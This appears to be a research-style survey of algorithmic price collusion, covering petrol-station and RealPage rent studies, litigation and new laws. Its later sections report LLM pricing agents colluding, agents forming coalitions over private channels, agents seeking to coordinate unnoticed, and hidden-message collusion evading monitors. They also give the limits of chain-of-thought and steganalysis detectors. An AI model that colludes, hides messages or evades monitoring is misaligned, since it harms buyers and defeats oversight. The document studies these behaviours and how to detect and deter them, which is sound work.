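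*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the research team, describes four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. For example, a station that went from four price changes a day to nine in June 2017, and began responding to rivals within minutes instead of hours that same month, had probably installed pricing software. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its sharpest changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

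Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins anyway, for instance because better managers are quicker to buy software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand such as Shell can subsidise software for its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on who manages any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

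A working paper of the same title by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) treats each postcode as a market and gives more detail about the smallest markets.

| Stations in the postcode | Which of them adopted | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No statistically significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The average price rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Margins rose by only 0.9 cents across all adopters with at least one competitor in their postcode. The published version adds markets with three stations and again reports higher margins only where every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins in those markets rose by almost 40%.

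The working paper used three measures of behaviour instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average increase of 9%. The estimated average effect therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers identify adopters. The result for small markets where every station adopted hardly changed between versions, so it deserves more weight.

Margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms needed this time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. They also found that, once both stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes appeared at about the same time as the higher margins.

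### What the petrol study can attribute to collusion

The software did not raise margins at stations without competitors, or at stations whose only competitor had not adopted it. If it raised margins elsewhere only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Both comparisons suggest that the software weakened competition between stations that used it. It may have helped some drivers at stations without competitors, because the highest prices those stations charged came down.

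Weaker competition may not be collusion in the narrower sense, which requires punishment. Matching a price cut is a mild response, and in the Vending-Bench example it barely hurt the seller that cheated. But a mild response is much more effective when it is fast. The rivals in that example took a day to respond, and it would have taken 127 days of lower profits to cancel the cheat's gain. If they had responded after ten minutes, the gain would have been about $0.26, and less than a day of lower profits would have cancelled it. Petrol stations with fast software may therefore avoid price cuts without any of them threatening a price war.

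Lee reports that Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. The German study found no such increase where only one of two stations adopted such technology, so a difference in speed alone doesn't explain its results.

The one-year delay fits the idea that the algorithms were learning, but a software update or a gradual loss of supervision by managers might also explain it. The working paper's data end in December 2018, so if a market adopted the software in mid-2017 and its margins began to rise a year later, the data would cover only about six months of higher margins. A brand might also have changed its whole pricing strategy when it introduced the software, so the estimates would combine the two effects. As a partial check, the researchers used local internet quality to predict adoption and got similar but somewhat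 larger estimates.

They also couldn't see which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations had the same supplier, their prices might have risen because they shared software rather than because two independent algorithms learned to coordinate. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence that any software supplier or petrol brand behaved anti-competitively. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help separate these explanations.

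### Rents set by shared software

American landlords provide a different kind of evidence, because many are known to have used the same supplier, the Texas company RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. RealPage's older products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

Economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim matched property managers' adoption of pricing software with apartment rents from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others when the local market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, as a landlord with better information would. But rents were higher where more landlords used the software, including in buildings without it.

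Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by first estimating how readily tenants move between buildings. They then compared actual rents with what landlords would charge if each sought only its own profit, and if users of the same software sought their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption matched actual rents better, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers used a similar approach in December 2024 and estimated the increase at about $70 a month, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023.

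The gap between $25 and $70 shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. Both estimates also depend on the model of tenants. If tenants are less willing to move than assumed, independent landlords would charge high rents too, which would look like coordination in the model.

The parties' own claims are weaker evidence. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting RealPage's software, while RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The landlord's increase is hard to interpret without a comparison to rents in similar buildings nearby, and the lawyer's claim could be true only in weak markets.

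### Amazon and Project Nessie

Online shops change prices often and can easily see each other's. Lee's review of field studies cites Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion among sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made a more serious allegation about Amazon itself.

In a complaint filed in September 2023, the FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products whose prices other online shops would raise if Amazon raised its own. The FTC says Amazon kept the higher price when the others followed, and that the scheme took more than $1 billion from American households. Amazon denies this and says the tool was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it abandoned the tool years ago.

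Sellers benefit from predicting a rival's response because raising a price alone reduces profit. In the two-seller example from the theory of price agreements, a seller that raises its price from 4 to 5.50 earns 2.25 more per round if its rival does the same, but 4.50 less if its rival stays at 4. A seller that had to commit to the increase for one round would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would follow before it could expect to gain.

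A federal judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim in 2024, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The judge had to assume at that stage that the FTC's facts were true, so the refusal means only that the alleged conduct could be illegal. The FTC brought the claim under a law against unfair methods of competition, which doesn't require an agreement between firms. The claim would have had difficulty under ordinary cartel law, because the FTC doesn't allege that the other shops agreed to follow.

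### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

The main American cartel law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The main EU and British prohibitions cover agreements and concerted practices. To use these laws, a regulator has to show that separate firms reached some kind of understanding.

Suppose two shops each buy a pricing agent from a different supplier. Each agent reads the other shop's public prices, learns that price cuts provoke retaliation, and settles on a price well above the competitive level. Buyers lose as much as they would to a cartel. An investigator looking for an agreement would find that the managers have never spoken, the agents have exchanged no messages, and no supplier has passed on confidential data. Each shop has only chosen its software and reacted to public prices, which firms are normally free to do.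 Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if it leads to tacit collusion.

Courts have good reasons to require an agreement. High prices can come from high costs or strong demand, so a judge often can't tell from prices alone whether firms are colluding. When people coordinate, the rule they follow ("I'll keep my price up as long as you do") exists only in their heads. Investigators can find communication between firms, however, and firms can choose to avoid it.

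Clark and Ershov point out that the pricing rule used by software is in its code. They cite proposals by Harrington and by Calvano and colleagues that authorities examine the rule itself and prohibit rules that tend to produce collusion. This would be easiest with a program that contains an explicit instruction to retaliate. In a language model, the rule is spread across a huge number of parameters and changes with the prompt, so a regulator would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, using simulated markets or statistical audits.

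Existing law applies more easily to a shared pricing service that uses rivals' confidential data. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the supplier as the hub and the competing firms as the spokes. The firms needn't speak to each other, because each has a contract with the supplier, and a court may infer that each joined knowing that the others had too.

Clark and Ershov mention a January 2023 lawsuit alleging that hotel operators in Las Vegas used the same software to coordinate their prices. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that separate contracts to use the same software did not in themselves restrain trade. By then the hotel guests who had sued were no longer claiming that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. The pooling of private data is therefore central to the case against RealPage.

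### The RealPage case

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024, and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In one, landlords agreed to share confidential data through RealPage. In the other, each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software that it knew would align its prices with its competitors'. The government noted that RealPage and landlords had used the phrase "a rising tide" to explain how the software would move rents together. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, arguing that rivals couldn't match its store of landlords' data without making similar agreements.

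The alleged coordination also included meetings, hosted by RealPage, at which competing landlords discussed their pricing strategies. RealPage's software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. Suppose such a rule lets a rent rise by 3% a week but fall by only 1%. A landlord would need two weeks to raise its rent by about 6% but six weeks to cut it by the same amount. If competing landlords all use this rule, each can expect the others to be slow to undercut it.

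The Justice Department filed a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. The settlement sets different rules for data used to recommend rents and data used to train the software's models.

| Activity | Limit on landlords' private data |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The owner's own data only, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Data at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
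| Geographic detail in the existing models | No finer than a state |
| Geographic detail in future models trained on sensitive data | No finer than the whole country |
| Surveying competing landlords | No new surveys |
| Meetings with landlords | No discussion of pricing strategies, or of trends based on private data |

As an exception for new buildings, RealPage may substitute data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if the new building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building. It may not use the same substitute data for two competing owners in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024.

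RealPage must also change the software so that limits on rent increases and decreases are symmetrical and each landlord chooses its own limits. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any landlord that wants the software to accept them automatically must set the conditions itself. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Justice Department can extend by up to 18 months.

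According to the theory, the ban on current data makes it harder for landlords to police each other. A model can learn from year-old lease records how tenants respond to rents, but not which landlord offered a discount last week. In experiments, language models with unequal access to rivals' prices also tended to charge less. However, the settlement allows the software to use public data, and landlords advertise many of their rents, so rivals could still notice and match a landlord who undercuts them openly, as in Germany.

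The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit, questioned whether the terms of the settlement would stop RealPage from continuing to act as an "algorithmic cartel manager". In *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), the Justice Department responded to eight public comments and stood by the settlement. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, so the case never produced a ruling on whether its software had broken the law.

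Approval of the federal settlement did not end the litigation. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is continuing its own case. RealPage has argued that the settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument. Several landlords have settled separately. LivCor, for example, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

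Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimates coordination cost renters in 2023 alone. The settlements reflect the risk that the renters would have lost at trial, and the Council's estimate may be too high. But if the estimate is roughly right, the settlements recover only a small part of what landlords gained, and a landlord who expected to pay no more than this would still have profited from coordinating.

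### California and New York

Two American states passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325 applies to every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends.

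The ban on coercion is the larger change, because a supplier could break it without any conspiracy among its customers. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case to trial. A plaintiff under California's antitrust law must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but no longer has to start with facts that tend to rule out independent action.

Under California law, two sellers that use the same general-purpose language model and show it each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they wouldn't be liable without a conspiracy or coercion. The high prices in Cao and Hu's model, where sellers follow the same AI without any understanding between them, could therefore remain legal.

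New York's law covers only rental housing and took effect in December 2025. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord may not use these recommendations to set rents if it knows the software works this way or recklessly disregards the possibility. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove a traditional agreement between landlords. In November 2025, RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally restricts advice even when that advice uses only public data.

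New York's approach covers more conduct than the federal settlement and is simpler to apply. It is also more likely to ban harmless software, since checking competitors' advertised rents before setting one's own is a normal part of competing.

### Britain and the European Union

The CMA's statement of March 2026 uses the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke's classification of four cases. In the first, firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In the second, they exchange information through a shared hub. In the third, they adopt algorithms that react predictably to each other. In the fourth, their AI systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The CMA is confident that existing law covers the first two cases, but may have to rely on market investigations in the others.

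The statement warns about shared confidential data and also advises firms that price with language models to consider testing how the model responds to different prompt wordings and adding explicit instructions against collusion. The experiments by Fish and colleagues support testing, since small changes in wording affected prices. They give less reason to trust an added instruction, because agents sometimes responded to instructions in ways the researchers hadn't expected.

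The CMA offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports illegal cartel activity, including algorithmic collusion. An employee who reports a cartel usually receives little of its profit, so this sum may be enough, even though a patient cartel member would in theory need a much larger reward. The scheme will be less useful against agents that learn to collude by themselves, because there may be no employee who knows about the collusion.

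EU law has dealt with coordination through software since at least 2016, when the Court of Justice ruled on Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system. The system's administrator had sent travel agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%, and the system then applied the cap. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting or reporting it. But a national court could not infer that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator had sent it.

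The ruling suggests how EU courts might treat agents that send each other proposals. A firm that sees its agent receive an offer to fix prices and does nothing takes a serious legal risk. But a firm has no offer to reject if the agents have only watched each other's public prices. Germany's Monopolies Commission considered this problem in 2018. According to Clark and Ershov, it wanted more evidence before changing the law. They report that it also suggested that firms might eventually have to prove their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and that the law might extend to the outside experts who supply the algorithms.

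### Who is liable when nobody told the agent to collude

Nobody can fine an AI agent, so any penalty has to fall on a person or firm. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee, so the firm can't escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price.

A firm's liability is less clear when an outside supplier runs the software. In another 2016 case, VM Remonts, a consultant in Latvia had used one company's prices to prepare competing bids for two others. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company could be liable for an independent contractor's conduct if the contractor was actually working under its direction or control, if the company knew of the anti-competitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted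 the risk. A firm might have trouble arguing that collusion was unforeseeable if it had read the published experiments and still told an agent to maximise profit without checking what it did.

But these rules only determine who is liable once there is an infringement. If two agents email each other and agree on a minimum price, as those in the Vending-Bench Arena did, their firms could well be liable even though no manager knew. There may be no infringement if the agents reach the same price by watching each other. Liability therefore depends more on whether the agents communicated than on what their principals intended. A cautious firm has good reason to stop its agent from messaging competitors, but the pricing experiments show that agents can keep prices high without messages.

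Suppliers can be liable too. The CMA warns that a pricing consultant could break the law by giving rival firms recommendations based on confidential information from each, or by helping them exchange it. The developer of a general-purpose language model is in a different position if it keeps its customers' data separate and doesn't know they compete. Making developers liable for every high price would be harsh, because the customer chooses the prompt and decides what the agent sees. But only the developer can change a tendency to collude that comes from training.

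### Whether strict rules would deter useful software

The CMA notes that pricing software can lower firms' costs, make it easier for new firms to enter a market, and help prices respond to shortages or changes in demand. A landlord whose software detects weak demand early may cut the rent sooner and leave fewer apartments empty. If penalties are heavy and the rules are vague, careful firms may give up such software while less scrupulous ones keep using it.

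The danger is greatest with rules about how a seller may respond to public prices. The German software responded to price cuts immediately, which probably discouraged stations from making them. But customers also want shops to match competitors' price cuts. A ban on fast matching could protect a station from rivals that lower their prices to compete, and a court would have trouble distinguishing that kind of matching from the kind that discourages price cuts.

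Limits on private data are easier to justify. A firm can learn from its own sales and from advertised prices without seeing its competitors' contracts, which independent firms would not normally share. The limits do disadvantage small or new firms, which have less data of their own, and the RealPage settlement's exception for new buildings is an attempt to reduce this disadvantage. *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, by the American law firm Fenwick, discusses whether the terms could be a model for safer pricing software in general. They might be for a shared service, but two petrol stations with separate software and public prices could comply with every limit on private data and still charge as much as the German stations did.

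## Tests of whether collusion can be detected

In the two-seller example from the theory of price agreements, 5.50 is the monopoly price if each unit costs 1 to make, but the competitive price if each unit costs 3.25. An overseer who sees only that both sellers charge 5.50 can't tell whether the price is monopolistic or competitive. Prices that move together are also weak evidence of collusion. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

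### Auditing a seller's past prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) give the hotel example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* and propose a more informative test. The auditor measures the seller's swap regret, or how much more it would have earned by replacing some of its prices with others. A competing seller has little swap regret because it already charges its most profitable price. A colluding seller's regret is the extra profit it forgoes by not cutting its prices.

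If both sellers in the example charge 5.50, either could have earned about 2.53 more per round by undercutting to 4.375, so each has a regret of 2.53. If both charge 4, neither could have earned more at any other price, so the regret is zero. The auditor doesn't have to find a message or read the seller's software. The auditor tests each seller separately, so an honest one can pass whatever its rivals do.

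A weaker test would compare a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and his co-authors show how a colluding seller could pass it. Suppose the seller can recognise customers with little to spend, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it fails the test for swap regret.

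The auditor also needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge, so the seller's software has to choose prices partly at random. In every round, it has to record the price, the quantity sold and the probability of each price. The auditor gives more weight to prices the software was less likely to charge. If the software had a one in ten chance of charging 4.375, each round at that price counts ten times.

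This takes a lot of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, r is the regret the auditor tolerates, π is the lowest probability the seller gives to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. Sales in each round lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten prices, the highest is 1, and the seller uses each at least 1% of the time. If the auditor tolerates a regret of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds, which would take more than 200 years at one round per second. That many rounds is enough even in the worst case, and a real audit might need far fewer. The random prices could also add as much as 0.1 to an honest seller's regret, twice what the auditor tolerates, and using them less often would require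 even more data.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the earlier requirement that the seller try every price. If the seller never charged a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it charged. If it never charged a lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales. A colluding seller therefore can't hide its regret by never testing low prices. But a seller that has always charged the competitive price could also fail the test, because it has no record of what would happen if it charged less. The method still needs a great deal of data, and the researchers consider it better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

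### What the audit misses and whom it wrongly accuses

The auditor usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost. In the two-seller example, a seller charging 5.50 has a regret of 2.53 at its true cost of 1. The regret falls to 0.78 if the auditor accepts 2 as a plausible cost, and to zero if the auditor accepts 3.25.

Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. The researchers conclude that a regulator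 with poor cost information would have to investigate the market as well as the prices.

However, the audit would catch the seller that set its prices at random in the market without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described. Its rival, the learning seller, would pass, so a regulator needs to audit every seller.

Sellers that are bad at pricing will also fail. The researchers don't consider this a serious problem, since good pricing algorithms are available and a firm has no sound business reason to use a bad one. A low price can also produce regret. If one seller charges 3 to attract new customers while its rival charges 4, it earns 16 instead of 18, so its regret is 2, nearly as high as the colluding seller's. An auditor could avoid penalising such discounts by counting only the profit a seller gave up by not cutting its price.

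### Reading an agent's reasoning

A language model's chain of thought might reveal why it charges a high price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined the reasoning of nine models in two-seller markets and eight of them in three-seller markets. The markets ran for 300 rounds and used the same demand formula as Fish and colleagues' experiment. Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness, meaning how well an agent's reasoning matches its conduct.

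Structural faithfulness is about which factors influence the price. With two sellers, another language model listed the claims in an agent's reasoning, such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". The researchers then used statistical tests to find which quantities helped predict later changes in others. An agent scored well if its claims matched the test results. With three sellers, the researchers compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict its own.

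Intent faithfulness is about whether the agent means to compete or cooperate. The researchers used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled each round's price competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was about the same. The intent gap measures how much the overall proportions of these labels differ between the reasoning and the prices, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap.

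The table below shows results for two sellers. Lee and Park's own profit scores use benchmarks that are too low for this market, so competitive pricing would score about 0.30 instead of 0. The profit gains in the table correct for this.

| Model | Profit gain | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
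| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.30 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most. Lee and Park report that it stated its cooperative intent accurately, although its structural score was low. GPT-5 had the highest structural score and still earned more than it would have under competition. With three sellers, it again had the highest structural score and priced above the competitive level. Across the nine models, the researchers found no significant relationship between structural faithfulness and profit.

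Lee and Park's experiment didn't test the claim in their subtitle that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion". They didn't give the reasoning to a monitor, ask it which sellers were colluding, and count its mistakes. The results show that a faithfulness score is a poor way to pick out colluders, which is unsurprising, since an agent can describe its collusion truthfully. An accurate statement of cooperative intent should make collusion easier for a monitor to detect. Lee and Park themselves write that a regulator could tell from the Claude models' reasoning alone that they were coordinating.

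The measures also work poorly on successful cartels. In one three-seller run, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Once prices stop moving, a statistical test has little to detect, so an agent that truthfully says it is watching its rivals may get a low structural score. If two sellers both hold the monopoly price, each is matching the other, so their prices count as neutral. A small intent gap therefore doesn't prove that an agent admitted to colluding.

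Lee and Park's more cautious conclusion, that an overseer shouldn't rely on reasoning alone, is still sensible because these agents had no reason to hide anything. If regulators penalised firms for what their agents wrote, firms would have a reason to prefer models whose reasoning sounded innocent. The Gemini agents in Neves and Bussmann's experiment were already looking for ways to coordinate without attracting attention.

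### Comparing what agents say with what they do

When agents work as a team, there may be no prices to audit, but an overseer can still check whether some members benefit at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this and tests 19 models on cooperative tasks. The three main settings are scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients. A formula scores each joint result and credits part of the score to each agent.

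The researchers can then calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more credit it would have received from its best available action if the others' actions had stayed the same. They define a coalition's advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two coalition members each fell 1 point short of their best result and the other agents each fell 3 points short, the advantage is 2. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

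In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public channel. In some runs, they also told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward.

| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to favour each other | Told to favour each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
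| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of showing an increase, and 11 or more would show one about a third of the time. By the same reasoning, 15 or more would show one only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that the instruction has an effect is much stronger.

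An extra channel also lets two agents plan better, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one private message, an agent that was not told to collude engages in ordinary teamwork, claiming a task that suits its skills and suggesting that the two of them avoid duplicating work. An agent that was told to collude proposes nudging the others into the heavy work while the pair do something easier.

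Messages and actions often pointed to different conclusions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In other cases, the pair gained an advantage and the judge noticed nothing. Writing style may also have affected the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its rating didn't change, while the wordier Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a higher one.

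An overseer who checks only the team's total score can also miss collusion. In the hospital setting, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared resources and were told to benefit themselves without lowering the total score. These coalitions usually gained an advantage, while their teams scored about as well as honest ones.

The framework requires the auditor to know which agents might form the coalition. In a team of ten, an auditor who didn't know which agents to suspect would have to check 45 pairs. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest team would trigger about two false alarms on average. Checking for larger coalitions would add many more combinations.

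### Agents with different owners

A firm can read its own agent's reasoning but usually not a competitor's. A platform where many firms' agents interact may see only their messages, their use of tools and the timing of both. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. One planned test is a procurement auction in which suppliers' agents secretly agree who will win each round, although every bid looks reasonable.

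The detector would combine several signals, such as an unexplained statistical connection between what agents write and who wins, and whether that pattern disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. The operator would set the alarm threshold using groups known to be honest, so that only 1% or 0.1% of them would trigger it. Ghanem labels all the error rates in the August 2026 paper as illustrative placeholders for future experiments, so there is no measured evidence yet that the detector works.

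The paper's theoretical limit doesn't depend on those experiments. Models can hide messages in ordinary text, as Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024, and the closer the result is to normal behaviour, the less any outside observer can learn from it. If ε measures the statistical difference between colluding and honest behaviour in the observed record, then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

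With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an ε of 0.005, no detector could catch more than 6% of colluding groups. If the observer saw only half of the colluders' messages, the limit would fall to about 4.5%. A longer record raises the limit because small differences add up. If 100 independent rounds each contributed 0.005, ε would be 0.5 and the limit would be 51%, though an actual detector might do much worse.

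The limit applies only to observers who can't see inside the models. Ghanem compares three recent approaches and reports that the one that reads a model's internal activity works best. Each owner could use such a method on its own agents, but a platform would need the owners' cooperation to use it on everyone's.

### Private bargains

When agents negotiate each sale privately, regulators and rivals have no public prices to compare. The regret audit doesn't fit such sales well, even if the seller hands over its records, because it assumes that a seller posts a price and observes how much it sells. A negotiated deal may also depend on delivery dates, discounts and earlier offers. If a buyer accepts 5.20 after rejecting 5.50, the record doesn't show whether a rival's agent had agreed not to offer less. An overseer would need the rejected offers as well as the final price, and ideally both sellers'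 records.

Secret discounts also make collusion harder to sustain, as Stigler argued. Private bargaining is therefore most worrying when the sellers' agents can talk to each other or share their sales records. An overseer with limited time would do better to examine those connections than to treat every confidential negotiation as suspicious.

### False alarms

If collusion is rare, even an accurate detector will flag more honest groups of agents than colluding ones. Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 groups, of which 100 are colluding, with a detector that catches 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 90 colluding groups and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, still slightly more than half of all alarms.

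Idowu and colleagues warned that false alarms like these could discourage legitimate teamwork if penalties followed automatically. The agents most likely to trigger a false alarm communicate often, divide up work and respond to the same information, as good teams do.

An overseer could require two kinds of evidence before acting, such as suspicious messages and an unexplained gain. If two detectors each had the error rates above and erred independently, requiring both would leave about 10 false alarms and still catch 81 of the 100 colluding groups. Real signals may not be independent, because a private channel can make two agents both talk more and work better together. COLOSSEUM's message ratings and regret measures also sometimes disagreed, which suggests that requiring both could miss many more colluders than this calculation implies.

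## Tests of measures that make collusion costly

Detecting collusion changes an agent's incentives only if detection has consequences. In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues sorted measures against human cartels into five types and proposed a version of each for AI agents.

| Family | Human example | Version for AI agents | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion from a platform | Lowers the profit from colluding |
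| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Immunity or payment for an agent that reports | Raises the profit from breaking ranks |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening of bids | Logs of messages and actions, random audits | Raises the chance of a penalty |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new sellers | Delayed price data, changing partners | Makes an agreement harder to reach or police |
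| Governance | Staff rotation, independent observers | Staged release, rotation of models, human power to shut agents down | Gives collusion less time to settle |

Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals, but other researchers have run experiments on some of them, mostly fines and instructions not to collude.

### A written prohibition against enforced rules

*Institutional AI* used the Cournot market from Lin and colleagues' experiment, where two firms sell the same two products and each firm can make one of them for 40 a unit and the other for 50. In the ungoverned version, the agents' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit. In another version, each prompt also included a notice that prohibited coordinating output, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in one product while leaving the other to the competitor. The notice said that the agents' decisions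 might be monitored, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

In the enforced version, a program compared each round's output and market shares with fixed thresholds. It flagged firms that changed output together, firms whose output stayed too similar, firms that concentrated on one product, and products that one firm dominated. Another program then applied penalties from a public rulebook. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension from all sales. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit that reduced the fine. The system kept a permanent log of every step, and each agent's prompt showed its own status and its rival's.

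The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs under each version, or 90 runs per version. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4. The tier depended on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under competition.

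| Outcome | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the highest tier | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

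Financial incentives probably explain much of the difference. Dividing up the products earns each firm 1,800 a round, about 356 more than competing. The prohibition did not change that gain, and the agents' objective was still profit. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a firm that expected to pay it in more than 57% of rounds would earn more by competing. At the 100% rate, that threshold falls to 20% of rounds.

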